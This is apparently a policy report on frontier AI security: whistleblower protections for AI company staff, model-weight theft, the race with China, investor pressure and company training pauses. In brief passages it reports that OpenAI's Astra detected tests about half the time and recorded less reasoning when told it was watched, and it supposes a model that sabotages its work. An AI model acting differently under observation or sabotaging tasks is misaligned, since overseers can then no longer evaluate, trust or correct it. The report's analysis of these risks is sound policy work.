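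Some of Trump's senior aides wanted more scrutiny of AI, but for reasons that predate most of the public warnings. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them in the spring, when one official called it a "red flashing light". A White House team had spent months on an order to review AI models. Trump dropped it in May but later signed a shorter version. The Hugging Face hack then added to the aides' fears. The voluntary testing framework, which CBS News says the White House finalised in August, probably also came from this earlier work.

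On September 29, three weeks after Coxon resigned, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Staff warnings may have made the announcement more urgent, but the aides' earlier concerns and the executives' lobbying could also explain it.

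The link is clearer in New York City, where Menin invited Coxon and used the hearing to promote a package of bills. One would give whistleblowers who report violations a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies. Others would create a city-run kill switch and require third-party validation of some systems before anyone uses them in the city. A city can't negotiate with China, however, and as of that hearing the federal government had dismissed calls for global governance, including the kind of international effort that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" requested.

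## What does the law protect, and what must stay secret?

Ordinary American whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry staff at frontier AI companies involve no lawbreaking. Suppose an engineer discovers that any colleague could copy her company's most valuable model weights without anyone noticing. She tells her manager, who does nothing. No general American law sets a minimum level of security for model weights, so unless the company has broken some other rule, it could fire her for reporting the problem.

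California's general whistleblower law has this gap. It covers employees in every industry, but only when they have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, recommended clear whistleblower protections for the industry. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

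### California's two routes

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the engineer can report a danger or report that the company has broken the new law.

Only a "covered employee" can use the first route, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include a theft of model weights that causes death, injury or loss of property, so a security engineer has a good claim to be covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who noticed the flaw while repairing the billing system might not be covered.

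The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

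Theft by a foreign state fits this definition poorly. The law covers risks from how a developer stores a model, so the engineer could argue that terrorists might steal the weights and use them to make a pathogen. But she may be more worried that a foreign army would steal the model and order it to attack a power grid. The Institute for Law & AI reads the law as excluding attacks that people direct, however large. Losing a military advantage to a rival doesn't count either. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so an employee can't use the law to object to lawful military use.

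The second route is probably better for her. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. If the company has promised to record all access to its weights, but any colleague can copy them without leaving a record, it may be breaking the law. Any employee can report that under California's general whistleblower law, whether or not she is a "covered employee". Unfortunately, employees have fewer violations to report if their company's framework makes fewer commitments.

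An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to her employer. The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the framework duty applies only to those above its $500 million revenue threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as one above the revenue threshold. Others may have qualified since, but the reports SB 53 requires for new models don't have to include how much computing power was used to train them.

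SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a manager, to another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem, to the state attorney general, or to a federal authority. It doesn't mention journalists or Congress, and it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority."

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company has to update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. The engineer's warning should therefore reach the board within about three months even if her manager ignores it. But the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause, a higher standard than the good faith she needs to use the channel. An honest employee with weak evidence could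 therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

If the company fires her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court can also issue temporary orders while the case continues. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the framework rules, so her lawsuit is a much bigger threat to the company than the retaliation fine.

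Legislators narrowed these protections as they amended the bill. They removed contractors, according to the California State Assembly. A critic quoted in the San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that the law had been "winnowed down to only certain people". That criticism is fair for the catastrophic risk route, but every employee can use the framework route, so the title's word "illusion" goes too far.

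### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI safety laws (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). New York's RAISE Act leaves protecting workers to the state's general whistleblower law.

That general law is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and dangers to public health or safety as well as lawbreaking. According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to even one person can be enough. So an engineer in New York would not have to predict 50 deaths, but she would still have to explain how stolen weights endanger public health or safety. That is easier if the model can help design a pathogen than if it would mainly help a foreign company catch up.

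Under New York law, employees should normally raise a concern with their employer before taking it to a public body, and she has already raised hers. She could now go to a state or federal agency or Congress, but the law doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would close much of the gap. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which means any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

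The engineer's discovery fits this definition almost exactly. She wouldn't have to show that the company had broken a law, that anyone had stolen the weights or that a theft would kill people. The bill would protect her if she told a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. It would also cover contractors and former staff.

Protection for reporting to a state attorney general is less certain. The bill covers law enforcement agencies in general, but *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), recommends adding state attorneys general explicitly. It also recommends protecting public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The bill's current text does not protect someone who talks to a journalist.

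The bill gives weaker protection to employees who report a dangerous model. They would have to reasonably believe that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law has such a test. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model sabotages some of its work, and her managers order a two-day review that finds nothing. The company could argue that the review was an appropriate response, and the researcher might have to go to court to find out whether the law had protected her.

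An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could usually sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

Double pay may still leave an AI engineer worse off. If she earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work, she would receive $600,000 plus interest. But she might also have lost $2 million in unvested shares, and Gitau and colleagues say the law on such shares is unsettled. They also want the bill to cover immigration status, since a foreign researcher who loses her job may lose her right to stay in the country. Researchers at independent organisations that test models for AI companies would often have no protection, because they don't work for the developer.

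Proving retaliation can also be difficult. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The bill would help in such cases because the employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the decision, as in California.

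The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Senator Chuck Grassley had tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Twenty-two groups support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

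Another proposal in Congress could weaken the engineer's position in California. The Great American AI Act, a draft later split into several bills, would impose a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. SB 53's worker protections are part of the state's labour code and might survive. But if Congress replaced the duty to follow a safety framework, the engineer could no longer report a breach of that duty as a violation of California law.

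### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can stop employees from speaking even when no statute does. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

After press coverage, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the terms or take away their earned shares. The law had little to do with this decision. The US Constitution's protection of free speech restricts governments, not private employers.

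Securities law offered a separate argument against OpenAI's contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to seek the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Sam Altman about the agreements, according to Grassley's office.

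If the allegations were accurate, the agreements were a serious problem, because they could have kept evidence from the officials best placed to judge it. But the SEC rule would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. The rule also does not cover weak security by itself, though the engineer could use it if the company had told investors that its weights were well protected while managers knew they were not.

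If she worked for a publicly traded company such as Meta, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also cover her. It protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress.

Since the dispute, California has banned contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports SB 53 protects. The federal bill would prevent companies from making workers sign away their rights under it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to also forbid companies from discouraging reports, as the SEC rule does. That would be an improvement, because an employee who believes an unenforceable contract is binding may never ask a lawyer about it. Neither SB 53 nor the bill bans non-disparagement agreements that cover only public criticism.

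### Europe

Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. A flaw that let anyone copy the weights could therefore be a breach by itself, so the engineer's main problem in the United States would not arise in the EU.

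The directive protects workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, unlike SB 53, it also protects their family members. This matters in the AI industry, where partners often both work.

The engineer could report the flaw inside the company or to the responsible European or national authority. If she reported it to an authority that took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, the directive would protect her for going to a journalist. It could protect her sooner if she had good reason to believe the public faced an imminent or obvious danger. An engineer in Paris or Dublin could use these rules through national law, but one in San Francisco would have trouble using them to challenge a dismissal under California law.

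The following table shows whom the engineer could tell under each rule, assuming she meets its conditions.

| Rule | What she must reasonably believe | Manager | State attorney general | Federal agency | Congress | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | The company broke a law, for example by ignoring its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an inquiry | No |
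| SB 53, as a covered employee | The flaw creates a danger from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| New York's general law | The company broke a law or endangers public health or safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federal bill, if passed | A security lapse could allow theft | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | A publicly traded company misled its shareholders | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
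| EU directive | The company broke the AI Act | Yes | No | No | No | In limited cases |

### Trade secrets, exports and classified work

Even a protected report can contain information that the engineer has no right to share. The location of the weights and the way the company controls access to them are probably trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a person disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The exception may not apply if the flaw breaks no law.

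It is safest to leave out the technical details at first. She can tell the attorney general that any employee could copy the weights undetected, and she doesn't need to name a server or hand over a password to do so. If investigators need more, she can ask a lawyer how to provide it. If she copies the weights as proof, she could lose the federal bill's protection, because it covers only "lawful" acts.

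California's SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests. The attorney general may send them to other parts of the state or federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

Export controls limit whom an employee can tell, because the United States restricts the transfer of some sensitive technology to foreigners. Telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in California, so a technical conversation with a foreign journalist could be risky. A report to an American agency is much less likely to cause this problem. The rules can also change fast. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same month they took effect, but reserved the right to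 reconsider.

Classified work has the strictest limits. Suppose the engineer finds the same flaw in a model on a classified military network. She can't explain it to a manager who lacks the right clearance, and SB 53 doesn't authorise her to give classified details to the state attorney general. She would have to go to a cleared security officer, the agency's inspector general (who investigates wrongdoing there), or a congressional committee through a procedure for classified information. Giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime even if the story benefits the public.

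Government work does give her one advantage. A federal law protects employees of government contractors who report wrongdoing, as Gitau and colleagues point out, and it can cover reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety. The law has exceptions for intelligence work, so she would need advice before relying on it. SB 53 might not help, since it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

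### When the government demands answers

An employee may also have to give evidence. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

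A legal demand makes it much harder for a company to call an employee disloyal for speaking. A private confidentiality agreement is not a valid reason to refuse to testify, and lying under oath is a crime. The federal bill would explicitly protect people who testify in or assist an agency's investigation.

But the investigators decide whom to call and what to ask. The FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, so it might not ask about a flaw that exposes weights but no customer data. It may also question executives who never heard about the flaw. If the engineer reports the flaw in writing, a request for documents might turn up her report even if the investigators don't know to call her.

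Some employees may hesitate to help a federal agency because they don't know where the information will go. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's blacklisting, are both vice chairs of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI risks and opportunities. There is no evidence that either has misused information from the FTC's investigation, but an Anthropic engineer could reasonably ask how the agency would protect what she tells it.

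Congress may also demand information. Democrats will control both chambers and have subpoena power from January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A committee could ask a company directly about the security of its model weights, even if it did not suspect the company of deceiving customers.

### The case against wider protection

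Wider protection could help adversaries by giving more people access to sensitive details. An agency that receives the engineer's report becomes another place to steal it from, and a state attorney general's office may be easier to break into than an AI company. This risk is a good reason to make reporting systems secure, but it doesn't justify leaving the flaw unfixed, since a spy inside the company may already know about it. The American rules above also protect only reports to managers and officials, not publication.

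The objection is much stronger against protecting employees who publicly disclose a flaw that hasn't been fixed. A sensible compromise would protect employees who warn the public that a serious flaw exists after officials have failed to act, but not those who explain how to exploit it.

Another objection is that vague standards invite disputes. An underperforming employee who expects to be fired could file a safety report first and then claim retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, which would make this more tempting, though the company could still present evidence to the contrary. On vagueness, Gitau and colleagues reply that courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for three decades in cases about federal employees. Unclear rules also hurt honest workers, since an engineer who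 can't tell whether the law protects her may say nothing. The federal bill's definition of a security vulnerability avoids much of this problem because it describes the flaw and doesn't require a prediction of the harm.

The San Francisco Public Press reports that some safety organisations, including a few funded by AI companies, worry that too much mandatory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage. This is a better argument against making companies publish technical details than against protecting confidential reports, which competitors never see.

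A more basic weakness is that officials who receive a report may be unable to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency services office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The engineer could therefore make a fully protected report and keep her job, but any colleague could still copy the weights. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to give an agency the expertise to check her claim and the authority to order a fix.

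## How do competition and money affect the response?

A frontier AI developer bears the full burden of protecting its models, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is deciding whether to cut its best model off from outside networks. The company would lose 10 because its lead over rivals would shrink, but the chance that a foreign state steals the model would fall from 40 to 10 per cent. A theft would do 20 in harm to the company and a further 100 to the rest of the country.

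| Who is deciding | Loss from a theft | Expected saving | Cost of protection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 20 | 30% of 20 = 6 | 10 | Decline |
| Company and country together | 120 | 30% of 120 = 36 | 10 | Accept |

The managers could care a good deal about their country and still decline, because their company would be paying 10 to save itself 6. A fine of 14 for each theft would change their minds, since the company would then expect to save 30 per cent of 34, or 10.2. If the government noticed only half of all thefts, the fine would have to be about 27. The company might accept without a fine if it had more to lose, since protection would save it 12 if a theft cost it 40.

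The former OpenAI researcher who expected "a slap on the wrist" for weak security guessed that the company was in roughly this position. According to a footnote in the 2025 Gladstone report, the researcher told Harris and Harris that nobody would be fired for bad security, but that executives who fell behind because of better security would lose their power and their "chance at glory".

A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, thought the penalty could be much worse. They told Harris and Harris that legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one unnamed developer might be. Harris and Harris explain that this meant moving the most sensitive research out of the companies, not closing them. Both people could be right, because the penalty may be small only because legislators don't know how weak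 the defences are. If so, a company has a strong reason not to tell them.

### Two arguments about China

People at AI companies cite the rivalry with China both as a reason to move fast and as a reason to secure the models first. Dario Amodei has made the best-known case for staying ahead. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared powerful AI to a country of 10 million people who are all Nobel Prize winners in any field. He did not want an authoritarian government to have it first, because it could direct swarms of drones and analyse intelligence.

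According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei wanted export controls to give the United States a two-year lead, and wanted to use part of that lead to work on safety rather than move as fast as possible. He said that if the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling for a slower pace but still insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

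Anyone who makes this argument has to assume that China would keep going if American companies slowed down, that the developer can control what it builds, and that the lead is real, meaning China can't simply copy the work.

Harris and Harris reject that last assumption. Until the companies are secure, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose". Security professionals told them a race could end with China noticing that an American company is close to building superintelligence, stealing what it needs, quietly sabotaging the company's remaining work, and giving the stolen technology to Chinese developers to finish. Harris and Harris conclude that companies hoping to win by going as fast as they can are quite possibly deluded.

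Their argument assumes that theft is likely, that better security can prevent it, and that the thief has enough chips and skilled people to use what it steals. It also assumes that Chinese developers can't catch up by themselves while the Americans are busy with security. That last assumption could be wrong, because Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while the security expert Harris and Harris consulted thought reaching SL4 would take at least 18 to 24 months. A company that stopped all development until it reached SL4 would probably lose its lead even if nothing were stolen.

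Most real choices are smaller. Suppose a company is eight months ahead and has one month of engineering time to spend, and the chances of theft are the same as in the first example. Spending the month on capabilities extends the lead to nine months but leaves a 40 per cent chance of losing all of it, so the expected lead is 5.4 months. Spending it on security shortens the lead to seven months but cuts the risk to 10 per cent, so the expected lead is 6.3 months.

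If theft does less damage, because a thief who is short of chips can close only half the gap, a month of capabilities work leaves a longer expected lead (7.2 months) than a month of security work (about 6.7 months). The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much a stolen model or method would help a country with fewer chips. The companies have admitted that their defences could not stop a determined state, which favours working on security, at least until they have fixed the worst weaknesses.

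Others doubt that China is a good reason to hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the lead is far too short to make superintelligence safe, which he says would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If those talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

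### Shares, listings and foreign money

Investors also give the companies a reason not to slow down. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public on June 1, 2026, about a week after raising $65 billion at a reported valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI, last valued at a reported $852 billion, filed a week later. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* noted that, in the same fortnight, both companies were calling for an international way to slow AI. It argued that such calls require no sacrifice, whereas a listed company has to satisfy shareholders every quarter.

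Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after a record $81 billion initial public offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. OpenAI was at an earlier stage in September, according to Axios.

Both companies had to decide that month how much inconvenience from safeguards their customers would accept. After complaints that its models refused too many legitimate requests, Anthropic released new versions that intervene 85 per cent less often on medical or biological questions and, for some users, about 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. A safeguard can also do harm, for example by stopping a nurse from asking about a dangerous dose, so Anthropic's change was not necessarily reckless. But a company about to sell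 shares has a strong reason to judge such cases in its customers' favour.

Employees own shares as well. An Anthropic engineer with 20,000 shares would have had about $2.1 million at the closing price on November 30, and would have gained about $290,000 that day. Even if nobody threatens this engineer, that much money is a reason not to warn the public. Kokotajlo and Coxon both put equity at risk to speak freely, but people who stay silent to protect their equity are much harder to count. Equity can also make speaking easier, because an employee who has sold enough shares to live on has less to fear from being fired.

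Going public also gives Anthropic's employees some protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act should now cover them, as it already covers Meta's. The company also has to tell investors things it might prefer to keep private. In its filing, it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

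Money from Gulf states raises a more direct security question. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners, including the Abu Dhabi company G42, announced a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. That July, WIRED reported that Amodei had told Anthropic's staff in a message that the company would seek Gulf investment even though this would probably enrich dictators. He was unhappy about this but thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

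A government that owns a small stake in a developer gets part of the profits and perhaps some influence over later decisions, while one that hosts a data centre may have physical access to the machines. The developer has to copy a model's weights onto those machines to run it there, so an employee who worries about theft has more reason to object to the data centre than to the investment.

The wider economy now depends on AI as well. About 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth is in those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A politician who supports a slowdown therefore risks lowering the value of many voters' savings.

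### What the companies gave up

AI companies have sometimes accepted commercial setbacks when staff or tests raised a concern. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own models. He still delayed the launch for almost a week of tests, a decision he called "painful". The tests showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg article.

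OpenAI gave up more in August 2026, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It did so after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, as did many other jobs that needed safer computers. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI gave no date for resuming the suspended work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

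The delay to Astra itself was short. By September 11, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). That demand gives some idea of what a longer delay would have cost OpenAI.

The pause gave OpenAI time to secure its computers, but it didn't settle whether Astra was safe. Safety testers found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

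OpenAI later disclosed another pause. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It did not quantify the cost. That month, Sam Altman also said the new focus on safety would be worth it because people needed to trust American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

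Continuing at full speed would have had drawbacks too. Several people responsible for safety had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that more researchers would leave if the company did not pause. Frontier researchers are scarce, so when staff are willing to quit, slowing down can put a company at less of a disadvantage than it seems.

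Anthropic has held back models as well. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.

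Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the pause would use up nearly half of it. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which he thinks American companies lead China.

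But the delay slows AI very little overall. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic's staff can still improve existing models, try new methods and use AI to help with both.

The estimate measures how much later dangerous AI will arrive, but the delay also has other purposes. Six weeks can be very useful for protecting a model if the company uses them well. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical employees, including leaders of capabilities research, to safety and security work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Moving them may slow capabilities work more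 than postponing the start does.

A smaller promise in the same essay could have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can exceed 14 days because the company repeats the wait with every model. Even the 60-day wait in their title would add far less time than the "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide.

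| Episode | What the company gave up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Almost a week before launch | Release after tests found less danger than feared |
| Mythos, February to June 2026 | By Amodei's account, much of a lead of several months | Release of the related Fable 5 in June |
| Astra, August 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, more for the largest run, and extra computing power | Release by September 11 |
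| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks before pretraining | Start planned for January |

These are real costs, and they weaken the charge that the companies only talk about safety. But the companies decided for themselves when they were ready to continue, and none has yet shown that it would give up its place at the frontier. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, as Tech Trenches points out.

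Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Some of that rise may have been unrelated to his essay, since a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Investors also had some earlier notice of a delay, because Anthropic's October filing had mentioned postponing pretraining by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches.

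The companies have been less willing to bind themselves in advance. In 2025 OpenAI added a statement to its safety framework that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic dropped one of its unilateral safety commitments in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A company that makes its promises depend on what rivals do is honest about the pressure it faces, but those promises are weakest when a competitor is reckless, which is also when the public most needs them.

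### Why they say they cannot slow down together

In the first example, protection cost the company 10 because its rivals kept developing AI while it worked on security. If every rival had to do the same work, the company would keep most of its lead. The cost might then fall to 3, and protection that saves the company 6 would be worth buying. OpenAI makes this argument for shared safety standards, which it says would keep careful companies from falling behind.

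But each company would do even better if the others were careful and it secretly was not. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone gains from cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Companies therefore need an agreement they can enforce, and they face three main obstacles to making one.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the old ones. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety.

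On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Competitors can share an opinion without having made an agreement, so the case looks weak if it rests only on speeches and essays. The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about any meeting where rivals discuss when to train a model. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks.

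A law requiring every frontier developer to meet the same standard would deal with the problem more directly than a waiver that let companies talk, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. Amodei now wants such binding rules. According to Diario TI, he compares them to the rules for aircraft and medicines, and argues that a single company that ignored the standard could endanger the public.

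Verifying shared limits is just as difficult. OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity, the measure of prediction that Jakub Pachocki proposed. But the company's published scores come from tests on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

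Even a simple delay is hard to confirm. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were fake. That hope is reasonable because many employees would know whether thousands of chips were busy, but at least one of them would have to be willing to speak up.

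Competition also makes outside inspection harder. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the public report because it could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This was a good reason, since publishing such methods could speed up everyone's research. A cleared inspector could see the evidence without publishing it, but rivals would have to trust the inspector's conclusions.

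Rivals outside the agreement are the third obstacle. Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot would not have to follow an American standard, and anyone can download a model once its developer publishes the weights. Companies inside the agreement might also do only the minimum. Mowshowitz doubts that the government could write a rule for risk reports that Meta or xAI could not easily get around.

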